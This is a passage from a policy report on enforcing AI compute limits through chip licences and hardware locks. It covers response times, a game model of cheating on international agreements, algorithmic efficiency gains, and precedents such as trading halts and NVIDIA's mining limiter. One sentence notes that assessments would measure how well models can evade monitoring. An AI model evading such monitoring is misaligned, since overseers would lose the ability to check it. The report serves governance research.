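Automating the decision doesn't stop the chips any sooner if people can review the case before the next licence renewal. For example, suppose a site's weekly licences all renew on Monday, an alarm goes off on Wednesday, and a panel takes two days to confirm it. The chips stop when their licences expire on Monday, as they would have if software had made the decision on Wednesday.

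If the alarm goes off on Sunday, the panel decides on Tuesday, a day after Monday's renewal, so the chips will run until the following Monday. Automation would have stopped them a week earlier.

The average gain is easy to calculate. A two-day review has a two in seven chance of running past a weekly renewal, and each time it does, the halt comes seven days later:

2/7 × 7 days = 2 days.

The validity period cancels out, so automating the decision saves, on average, exactly the time people would have spent on the review. In that time, the 100,000-chip site could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run.

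An authority could get most of this benefit without letting software order a halt. When an alarm went off, the licensing system could automatically switch the site from weekly licences to daily ones until the panel had decided. In the Sunday example, the chips would receive a one-day licence on Monday and stop on Tuesday. If the alarm was false, the owner would lose no computing time, provided the network kept working. This response is very narrow, and the authority could undo it by issuing a normal licence.

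Automating detection would often save more time than automating the decision. If inspectors visit every 90 days, an owner who starts cheating just after a visit may have 90 days before anyone notices, then two days during the review and up to 30 more before a monthly licence expires. Removing the review would shorten the 122-day maximum by less than 2 per cent.

An automatic decision still matters when people need much longer to decide than a licence lasts. For example, rival governments might argue for two months over whether one of them had cheated, and if licences kept renewing in the meantime, the 100,000 chips would perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that a certain kind of alarm suspends renewals until they settle the dispute. Automation also matters when a run is so close to completion that it could finish within two days. In that case, the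 earlier rule for acting before review favours a halt.

The remaining case is harm that happens within hours. Aarne and Petrie considered whether a state could break the rules and do catastrophic damage, or gain a decisive advantage, before others had time to respond. If so, they argue, rules built into the chips would be safer than an agreement that only verified compliance. In April 2025 they found this scenario not particularly plausible, because with nearly continuous verification the state would have to succeed within hours.

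Their assessment concerned contests between states. Someone who stole a finished model would not need a training run and could start misusing it at once, so even a daily licence might be too slow. A rule already on the chip would be fast enough, but it would work only if the chip could tell misuse from ordinary use, which it often cannot.

### How much of a head start an agreement can survive

A delay of a few weeks in enforcement may not ruin an agreement between states if cheating for that long gains a state very little. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple game between two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Each bloc can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one catches the other cheating, both abandon the agreement and race to build the most powerful AI.

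The model has these quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.
- Winning the race is worth U, and losing it is worth 0.
- The race has a probability d of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both.
- If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that cheated first has a probability P of winning.

Cheating is therefore worth U × (1 − d) × P on average. A bloc does better by keeping the agreement if this is less than 1, which means

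P < 1 ÷ (U × (1 − d)).

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74, so cheating is worthwhile only if the first to cheat has at least about a 75 per cent chance of winning. They think a verification system could probably detect cheating quickly enough to keep the first cheater's chance of winning below that level.

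The 10 per cent comes loosely from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent or more. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because they were considering a world without coordination and wanted to include lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers. The value of winning is more of a guess. A state that valued every extra piece of territory or wealth equally might put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it had might put it close to 1.

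That guess matters a great deal, as the thresholds for other values show.

| Value of winning (U) | 5 per cent chance of catastrophe | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 84 per cent | 89 per cent | Cheating never pays |
| 1.5 | 70 per cent | 74 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 2 | 53 per cent | 56 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 4 | 26 per cent | 28 per cent | 33 per cent |

Evenly matched blocs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a race in which neither has a head start. Where the threshold is below 50 per cent, as it is throughout the bottom row, a bloc is better off cheating even if the other side detects it immediately, so faster enforcement would not save the agreement.

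The appendix also gives the wrong threshold for the chance of catastrophe above which cheating is never worthwhile. The threshold should be 1 − 1/U, not 1/U, and the two are equal only when U is 2. For a prize of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, not 67 per cent. For a prize of 4, it is 75 per cent, so the appendix's figure of 25 per cent would make a very fragile agreement look safe. The error does not affect the main example.

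Aarne and Petrie admit that treating losing the race as no better than a catastrophe is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example falls from 74 to 61 per cent. Cheating becomes more attractive because a state that cheats has less to fear from losing.

False alarms would also weaken the agreement. In the model, blocs detect only real cheating, but a faulty sensor might convince one bloc that the other had cheated. A race between equals is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each bloc. If there were a 20 per cent chance that a false alarm would end the agreement, keeping it would be worth 0.935 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to 69 per cent. Besides idling chips, a wrongful halt between states could thus do greater harm by making both sides less willing to rely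 on the agreement.

In the model, d is each bloc's own estimate of the danger. A more dangerous race makes the agreement more stable, because neither side wants the race to start, but only if governments believe in the danger. A bloc that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent would cheat if it had a 67 per cent chance of winning, however large the real risk was.

The model does not specify how quickly a head start improves a bloc's chances. If each month of undetected cheating added five percentage points to a 50 per cent chance, the cheat would need almost five months to reach 74 per cent, and a one-month delay in enforcement would be tolerable. If faster AI progress meant that each week added five points, the cheat would need less than five weeks, and a monthly licence would use up most of that time. These rates are invented, but they show why the required response time depends on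 how fast AI is advancing.

Enforcement can affect who wins. Aarne and Petrie conclude that P would generally be higher under built-in rules than under verification, because the bloc that had kept the agreement would still have locks on its chips. But if an agreement based on verification collapsed, it would leave a large stock of unrestricted chips available for a sudden race.

The game also ends the first time anyone detects cheating, whereas a regulator and a company would deal with each other repeatedly. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a company that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its violation, which the regulator must then detect again. Better monitoring can end this cycle if the regulator invests enough in it, but below that level, more monitoring may just create more work. A chip developer might similarly find a new way to split a large run into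 pieces that each look permissible, and stopping the last version quickly would not help much against the next.

### Efficiency gains against fixed caps

Even a cap that chips enforce perfectly becomes weaker over time, because developers learn to train better models with the same amount of computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 sets of test questions, and then described each model with the equation

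C = k × log F + b.

Here C is the model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the training methods. To separate k from b, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, because models of the same generation share the same methods and data. This gave k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

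e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that takes 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP to reach now will take only 10^26 FLOP in two years. A government that kept its cap at 10^26 FLOP would then be allowing models it had originally meant to forbid.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations give different values of k, and the resulting yearly gains range from no improvement to 50-fold. An estimate based on the models with the best training methods, rather than the most capable models, is about ninefold. An older estimate, from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), is much lower, at about 1.7-fold a year. They found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

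| Yearly efficiency gain | Original computation that 10^26 FLOP matches after two years | Time until a cap must fall to a tenth to have the same effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | 2.8 × 10^26 | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 8.1 × 10^27 | 13 months |
| 50-fold | 2.5 × 10^29 | 7 months |

Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains were the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If large runs gain most, the sixfold figure would overstate the gains in small runs, and a low cap would stay effective for longer than a high one.

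According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. At a sixfold yearly gain, this tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress.

Chips with updateable rules could enforce a cap that falls over time. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last only a month, so that authorities can correct mistakes quickly, and that later ones might last longer unless AI development speeds up. With three-month rulesets and sixfold yearly gains, each update would have to cut the cap by about 36 per cent to keep the same models out of reach. If states cannot agree on a new ruleset and extend the old one, the unchanged cap will allow steadily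 more powerful models.

Licence validity periods would also have to shrink as AI training becomes more efficient. Suppose an authority accepts 30-day licences because a month of computing is just short of what a dangerous model requires. Two years later, at the same rate of progress and on the same chips, the equivalent period would be 20 hours. In the invented network model above, 20-hour licences would stop sites about 38 times a year, whereas 30-day licences would almost never do so. Preventing forbidden runs by withholding licences therefore means accepting more wrongful halts over time, a problem that a rule checked on the chip avoids.

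Operation counts may become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to combine tests of finished models' abilities with assessments of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Outside evaluators would take part. These measures are sensible, but a chip cannot obtain them with a counter. The more a rule relies on them, the more enforcement has to wait for people to report their findings, and the more the validity period matters again.

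### RAND's model of falling costs

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how falling costs affect attempts to keep dangerous AI away from people who might misuse it. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, and the gap grows between their number and the number the authorities will tolerate. Enforcement then takes more work, and may eventually take more than the authorities can sustain, even though their policy has not changed.

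In this model, controls that make a capability more expensive delay it for a limited time. If costs fall sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for training computation, a control that doubles the cost delays the capability by less than five months, and one that raises the cost tenfold delays it by about 15 months.

Sytsma finds that authorities can extend this period by investing in kinds of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. This supports automation, since chips that check their own licences create little extra work when another thousand companies buy them. But inspections and appeals grow roughly in line with the number of owners, so an automatic system with good human review would still become more expensive to run, and the authority might be tempted to save money on the review.

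Locks also cannot restrain people who no longer need many chips. If the computation needed for a given model kept falling sixfold each year for four years, a bold assumption, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 8 × 10^22. Sixteen chips could do that computation in less than five months, and a cluster that small might be exempt under a flexHEG baseline ruleset. backslashN worries that unmonitored computing may soon be, or already is, enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, which could be considerably more than most of the 2026 Claude models used.

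Sytsma recommends using the time gained from controls to build defences and to govern the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory equipment and materials, which could stay scarce long after the models become easy to obtain.

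## Field evidence from remote lockouts and automatic pauses

No governance lock is in use on AI chips, so the closest evidence of real failures comes from other industries. Lenders, stock exchanges and manufacturers have used remote locks and automatic pauses for years, and their records show some of the ways such systems fail and recover.

### How borrowers responded to a lock

Fenix International sold small solar power systems to off-grid households in Uganda. A typical system could run lamps and a radio and charge mobile phones. Customers paid in instalments, and if a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until they paid again. Customers who had finished paying could use the system as security for a cash loan for school fees. If they missed a loan payment, the battery locked in the same way. Fenix rarely repossessed equipment after a default because reaching remote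 homes cost too much.

In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested how much the lock affected repayment. In 2019 they offered Fenix customers loans of about $81, repayable at about 80 cents a day for 100 days. They randomly divided the customers into groups. Some were offered a loan with a lock, and others were offered the same loan without one. A "surprise" group was offered the loan with a lock and then learned, usually after accepting, that the lock would not apply.

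| Group | Expected a lock when accepting | Lock in force | Share of the loan repaid after 150 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lock | No | No | 57 per cent |
| Surprise | Yes | No | About 61 per cent |
| Lock | Yes | Yes | 70 per cent |

The surprise group separates two explanations for the higher repayment. Borrowers in the surprise and lock groups had all agreed to a lock, so the nine-point difference between them measures the lock's effect on behaviour. Nobody in the surprise or no-lock groups had a working lock, so the four-point difference between them measures how much the offer of a lock attracted people who were more likely to repay. This second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

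After 200 days, 66 per cent of borrowers with a lock had repaid in full, compared with 47 per cent of those without one. Every borrower received the same text-message reminders, so reminders alone don't explain the difference. The lock also raised the lender's annual return, by 38 percentage points according to the working paper and by 49 according to the version that Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

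Half of the borrowers with a lock went without power for at least 50 of the first 200 days, although some may have chosen not to pay on days when they did not need electricity. Gertler and colleagues show with an economic model that a stronger lock can leave people worse off overall, because it encourages repayment among those who have the money but only punishes those who have lost their income. An AI company that cannot renew its licences because of a network failure is in a similar position to a borrower with no income, since a harsher penalty would not help it comply.

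Locks affect who accepts an offer, and that effect could be less helpful with AI chips than it was with loans. Only 44 per cent of customers who were offered a loan with a lock took it, compared with 51 per cent of those offered one without. The lock put off the households that placed the highest value on their electricity. This helped the lender, Fenix, because people who expected to default were more likely to stay away. But if buyers who planned to break the rules bought unlocked chips elsewhere, a regulator would be left controlling the most law-abiding owners.

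Fenix also made an administrative mistake on 169 of the 1,031 loans in the trial, starting them under the wrong contract, so the lock could be on when it should have been off, or the reverse. These mistakes lasted 17 days on average. The trial was more complicated than Fenix's normal business because it used three versions of the same loan, but an authority that issued different licences to thousands of AI companies would have many chances to make similar errors.

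### Trading halts in China and the United States

Many stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices move too far in one day. These "circuit breakers" are meant to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. They are among the closest examples of a narrow response that ends by itself, because a short halt ends after a fixed time without anyone having to lift it.

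China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it a week later. The United States has had one since 1988, and the current version halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15-minute halt | Rise or fall of 5 per cent | Fall of 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent |
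| Halt for the rest of the day | Rise or fall of 7 per cent | Fall of 20 per cent |
| What happened | Both limits reached on two days | Only the 7 per cent limit reached, on four days |

On 4 January, the first trading day under the Chinese rule, the main index fell 5 per cent and trading stopped at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but by 1:33 p.m. the fall had reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the market reached the 5 per cent limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7 per cent limit at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. Investors had less than 15 minutes of trading all day. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of Finland's central bank, reported that Shanghai share prices were by then 12 per cent lower than at the end of December.

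The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the commission said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good. It had detected each price movement correctly and stopped trading as designed. The rule itself was at fault, so more accurate detection would not have fixed the problem.

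The American halts went more smoothly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records that on 16 March the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, passed the 7 per cent limit one second after the market opened. On each of the four days, the exchanges stopped trading in all their listed shares and funds, more than 9,000 in total. Reopening began 15 minutes later, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within another 15 minutes.

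The same four days also allow a rare comparison of automatic and manual halts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date), did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Automation would therefore have saved only about a minute, but the staff were already on the call waiting for the announcement. People who first had to investigate whether a rule had been broken would have taken much longer.

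About 5,000 trades in options, another type of contract, also got through after the halts had begun. The exchanges later cancelled them, which was possible because a trade is an entry in records that the exchanges control. But if an AI chip kept working for a minute after it should have stopped, its owner would already have the results.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were judging a system they ran or used. Four successes are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of working four times in a row. The exchanges have further evidence from rehearsing the procedure four times a year.

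Setting China's two limits so close together seems to have been a serious design mistake. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day. In the United States, a further fall of six points would only have caused another 15-minute halt. The S&P 500 fell by more than 7 per cent on all four of the American days, so the same price movements would have closed the market early each time under China's limits.

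American exchanges had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 4.54 per cent stopped trading for half an hour, and a second limit closed the market 24 minutes after it reopened. The Working Group notes that setting the limits so close together may have added to the selling. Designers of AI chips could face the same problem if a mild slowdown came just before a full halt, because an owner who saw the slowdown would know very little time remained.

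### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Investors who fear that a halt will trap them may sell sooner, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, used a theoretical model to show how a circuit breaker could increase the price swings it was meant to prevent. China's regulator blamed this effect when it suspended its circuit breaker, according to Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*.

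In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the market approached a limit, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed roughly the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Traders also became more eager to buy or sell immediately, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not grow. The distance to the limit had no significant effect on jumps in a comparison period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. This suggests that the circuit breaker itself contributed to the jumps, although the system lasted only four trading days.

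Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a broader effect in the United States. They compared a model market with and without a circuit breaker, then tested the model's predictions on American futures prices from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading increased as the market neared a limit, and large falls became more likely. Bad news can push a market toward its limit and also make it volatile, so the price data alone cannot show how much of the effect the circuit breaker caused.

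Other research on March 2020 suggests there was no magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The Working Group also saw no evidence of the effect. It noted that prices kept falling after the 7 per cent halts but never reached 13 per cent, so neither limit seemed to attract them. That argument is weak, because the fear of a halt would have its greatest effect just before the market reached 7 per cent.

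Researchers also disagree about what happened after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that the American halts increased volatility immediately after the market reopened but encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, doubts that the halts were needed. Chen said in an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the limit. Chen recommends wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile, and triggers that detect disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

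The evidence is mixed, but it gives designers a reason to consider what AI companies would do if they expected a halt. Rushing would gain them nothing under a fixed limit on operations, because each operation uses the same amount of the allowance whenever the chip performs it. But if a licence expires on a set date, an owner who normally keeps chips busy 60 per cent of the time could do two-thirds more work before then by running them constantly. An early warning would help an honest owner save work or appeal, but it would also give a cheat time to rush.

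Subrahmanyam's model also covers a second market. As traders move there, prices become calmer in the main market and more volatile in the second. Owners of locked AI chips might similarly move their work to unlocked chips. An authority that looked only at the locked chips could mistake the shift for success.

### Genuine software that failed a licence check

In August 2007 Microsoft accidentally told thousands of paying customers that their copies of Windows were not genuine. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to a wrongful halt caused by a licensing office.

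Microsoft used online servers to check for pirated software. An employee mistakenly sent unfinished code to the live servers, which had not yet received a related upgrade for encrypting product keys. The servers then rejected valid requests. According to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*, the problem lasted from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on a Friday to about 11:15 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 20 hours. The company counted fewer than 12,000 affected systems.

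Microsoft fixed a related fault in less than half an hour by removing the new code. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that the company expected this to fix the licence checks too, but lacked the monitoring to see that it had not. Microsoft noticed the checks were still failing only when customers complained on its forum and to its support staff. Some support staff made matters worse by telling customers the fault might last until Tuesday.

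The computers kept working during this time. Users lost some visual effects, a feature that improved performance, optional updates and part of the built-in protection against malicious software, but they could still install security updates. The narrow response kept the damage small. Still, an anonymous software consultant in Germany wrote in a comment on Microsoft's account that the fault had led to two hours of phone calls and searching. The consultant had also wrongly accused a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the licence key.

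Repairing the servers did not automatically restore the computers. Each user had to visit Microsoft's website and repeat the check, so anyone who did not know this could have been without the features for more than 20 hours. AI chips could have the same problem after a licensing error if every owner had to request a new licence. A data centre with thousands of chips would need a way to restore them all at once.

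Microsoft had designed the system to treat a copy of Windows as genuine if the computer could not reach the servers. This did not help in August 2007 because the servers were reachable but returned incorrect results. One reader asked why Microsoft had not disconnected them during the repair, which would have made every check succeed.

A licence lock on AI chips could not use that safeguard, because an owner could then avoid enforcement by unplugging the network cable. Microsoft had protected its customers from failed connections, but the designers of a chip lock have to worry about those as well as incorrect refusals.

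Cherry (2007), in *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*, criticised Microsoft for refusing to call the failure an outage. The company's distinction was technically correct but made no difference to a customer whose computer had lost features. The dispute also shows that an authority's count of its own mistakes can depend on how it defines a mistake.

### A mining limit on graphics cards

In 2021 cryptocurrency miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA tried to make its new RTX 3060 card less attractive to miners. The card detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and cut their speed roughly in half, while other work could continue at full speed. The limit is a real example of the selective throttling that Ma and Forzani simulated.

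NVIDIA divided the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining among the chip, the card's firmware and the driver, the software that connects the card to the computer. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*, the company said these parts would check one another and users would not be able to remove the limit. A month after the card went on sale, NVIDIA itself released a test driver without the full restriction. A company spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

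NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that many other websites were offering it. The driver removed the limit only in some configurations, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* described the restriction as now almost irrelevant on the RTX 3060. The checks between the parts were meant to block altered software, so they did not stop a driver that came from NVIDIA itself.

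NVIDIA put similar limits on later cards, and miners eventually found software that got around those too. *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series*, published by The FPS Review, reported that an updated driver restored the limit in 2022 and noted that miners might want to avoid the update. A weakness of this approach was that NVIDIA needed owners to install a driver that would make their cards less profitable.

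Later that year, Digital Trends reported that another update appeared to have removed the limit completely. By then few miners wanted the cards. TechPowerUp attributes this to a collapse in cryptocurrency prices and a change to Ethereum that made graphics cards useless for mining it, and says the limit had not helped.

A licence lock could avoid some of these problems, since an owner who refused updates would still need new licences. But if the lock were in firmware, the manufacturer could accidentally sign and release a version without it, as happened with NVIDIA's limit.

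### Farm machinery taken from Melitopol

*Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, reports that in 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 machines from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The machines were worth nearly $5 million and included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. The soldiers moved at least some of them about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where nobody could start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely.

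Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credited the dealership with disabling the machines. People in Ukraine had also been able to follow the machines' journey using the satellite positioning equipment on board. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* reported that some had ended up at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The lock kept the people who had taken the machines from using them, at least for a while, but it did not get the machines back.

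The whole account comes from one Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name. It leaves out when the dealer sent the command and how long the lock took to work. Babel's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* reports that he also believed the new holders had found specialists in Russia to bypass the lock. The reports from that time do not show whether the specialists succeeded.

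The case supports remote disablement of stolen goods, but the people who took the harvesters apparently did not block the signal that disabled them. Smugglers of AI chips could block such a signal, so Petrie's designs rely on expiring licences.

### Speed, mistakes and recovery

The following table compares the cases on the qualities that matter most for AI chips.

| Case | How quickly it acted | Errors or unintended effects | Recovery | How well it held | Who could order release |
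| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar loans | After a missed payment | 16 per cent of loans began under the wrong contract | After the next payment | Bypassing not studied | Borrower, by paying |
| Chinese trading halts | Automatically at the limit | Regulator judged that the rule did more harm than good | 15 minutes, or the next trading day | Regulator suspended the rule after four trading days | Timer; regulator for the whole rule |
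| American trading halts | Automatically at the limit; about a minute by hand for futures | About 5,000 options trades got through | 15 minutes, plus up to 15 more for large companies' shares | Worked on all four days | Timer |
| NVIDIA mining limit | While the card was mining | NVIDIA released a driver without the full limit | NVIDIA removed the limit in 2022 | About a month on the first card | NVIDIA |
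| Windows validation | At the next licence check | Fewer than 12,000 genuine systems rejected | Nearly 20 hours, then a new check by each user | Attacks played no part | Microsoft, after the user repeated the check |
| Melitopol machinery | Unknown | None reported | None reported | Worked at first; later result unknown | Probably the dealer |

Many of the known errors came from administration and software releases. Fenix staff assigned the wrong contracts, a Microsoft employee sent out unfinished code, and NVIDIA published the wrong driver, all without any component breaking. Even a very reliable lock for AI chips could therefore cause wrongful halts if the organisation running it made mistakes. These cases were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show how common such mistakes would be, but they suggest that an authority should test each change on a few chips before applying it to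 all of them.

Recovery was fastest where the conditions for release were clear beforehand. An American exchange could reopen without deciding whether the halt had been justified, and a Ugandan borrower knew exactly which payment would restore the electricity. Microsoft's customers, however, had to wait for Microsoft to find its own mistake. For AI chips, this favours a fixed time limit or automatic release after a valid payment or document, at least where releasing a guilty owner's chips poses little danger.

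The cases also show that narrow limits reduce the harm from errors. Windows users could keep working, while China's circuit breaker closed the whole market. But people can still get around a narrow limit, as miners did with NVIDIA's restriction, which affected only one kind of calculation.

### State adversaries and dangerous training runs

None of these locks faced a government determined to defeat it. The Ugandan borrowers had little to gain from an expensive attack on a small battery, and investors could not alter the exchanges' computers. Nobody attacked Microsoft's servers in 2007. Cryptocurrency miners had money and technical skill, and although each only wanted to earn more from ordinary graphics cards, they still defeated the lock.

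Melitopol comes closest to a test against a state because members of a national army took the machines. But taking tractors is different from running a state programme to break a lock. The 27 machines were worth less than $5 million in total, while a government seeking a military advantage from AI could spend billions and keep trying for years. The failure of several harvesters to start on arrival is very weak evidence that a lock on AI chips would survive that effort.

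Missing a violation could also matter far more for AI chips than for loans. Fenix could benefit from its locks even though a third of the borrowers who had one still did not repay in full within 200 days. An authority trying to prevent a dangerous training run might need to stop every attempt, so a lock that improved compliance by 19 percentage points could be useless to it if a single developer got through.

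American exchanges changed the length of their trading halts in 1996 and the limits that triggered them in 1997, 1998 and 2012, after seeing how earlier versions worked. China dropped its trading-halt rule within a week. Both could correct their mistakes because the market survived a bad trading day, however expensive. Operators of AI chip locks could correct wrongful halts in the same way, but they might not get a second chance after missing a dangerous model.

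An authority that enforces limits through AI chips might not know that it had missed a forbidden training run. A lender can see whether money has arrived, an exchange can see every trade, and NVIDIA could read in the press that its mining limit had failed. But a government that trained a dangerous model on unlocked chips would have strong reasons to hide it, so the authority could have a perfect record on the chips it controlled while forbidden training took place on others.

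## Expert assessments of feasibility and abuse

Nobody has tested a governance lock on AI chips against a government determined to break it, so decisions about building one depend heavily on specialists' judgement. Most specialists who have written about such locks think they are possible but not ready. They disagree more about how soon a useful version could be ready and whether anyone should control it.

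### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, made the broadest assessment by reviewing policy and engineering papers and sorting their proposals into 20 mechanisms. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from the nine "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to describe an invention's progress from idea to product.

| Rating | Readiness levels | Meaning | Examples |
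| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Suspending cloud customers, export controls, physical inspections |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Hardware off-switches, on-chip operation counters, flexHEG |
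| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only if several parties sign |

Ansari rates remote disablement as a research problem technically but as speculative politically, because many states would refuse to let someone else hold the power to disable their chips.

Today, cloud companies can suspend customers, governments can restrict exports, and regulators can require developers to report large training runs. People make the decisions in all three forms of enforcement.

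Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. A national regulator can demand a cloud company's records and punish it for lying, but rival governments can't do this to each other. They need evidence that doesn't depend on trust, so the review puts on-chip counters, off-switches and flexHEG devices at the core of a treaty system. Proof of training is also core. A developer keeps records that let an inspector repeat parts of a training run and confirm how the developer made the model. Physical inspection is the main core mechanism that is more mature, since inspectors could start now.

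The review names four mechanisms as priorities for research funding. Three of them (counters, proof of training and flexHEG's verifiable records) mainly produce evidence. Only hardware licensing would directly restrict what a chip can do.

Software that detects AI training can be ready for monitoring before it is reliable enough to trigger a halt. Ansari reports that such software can recognise training from measurements such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, and rates it as deployable where the computer's operator cooperates. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other work and an authority used it to test 1,000 innocent sites every day, it would raise 50 false alarms a day, or about 18,000 a year. Analysts could treat these as weak leads, but a system that stopped chips after each one would be unusable. The software also detects only whether training is happening,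 and most training would be legal. Nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work, and the review found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

Security is another reason for caution. RAND warned that the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also points to Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs inside a processor. Researchers repeatedly bypassed it, including by disturbing the processor's voltage. A chip lock would be a different device, but SGX had these flaws even though it came from one of the world's most experienced chipmakers.

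O'Gara and colleagues were similarly cautious after their workshop in August 2024. For each mechanism, they set out what engineers know about its feasibility, how an adversary might attack it and what research is still needed. Their agenda covers private but verifiable reports of how much computation a job used, and licences that restrict chips. One of the main open questions is still whether a lock can resist tampering.

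### How long a lock would take

In CNAS's January 2024 estimate, Aarne, Fist and Withers expected the development of adequately protected chips to take 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, they expected it to take about four more years for enough of these chips to come into use. The whole process would therefore take about five and a half to eight years.

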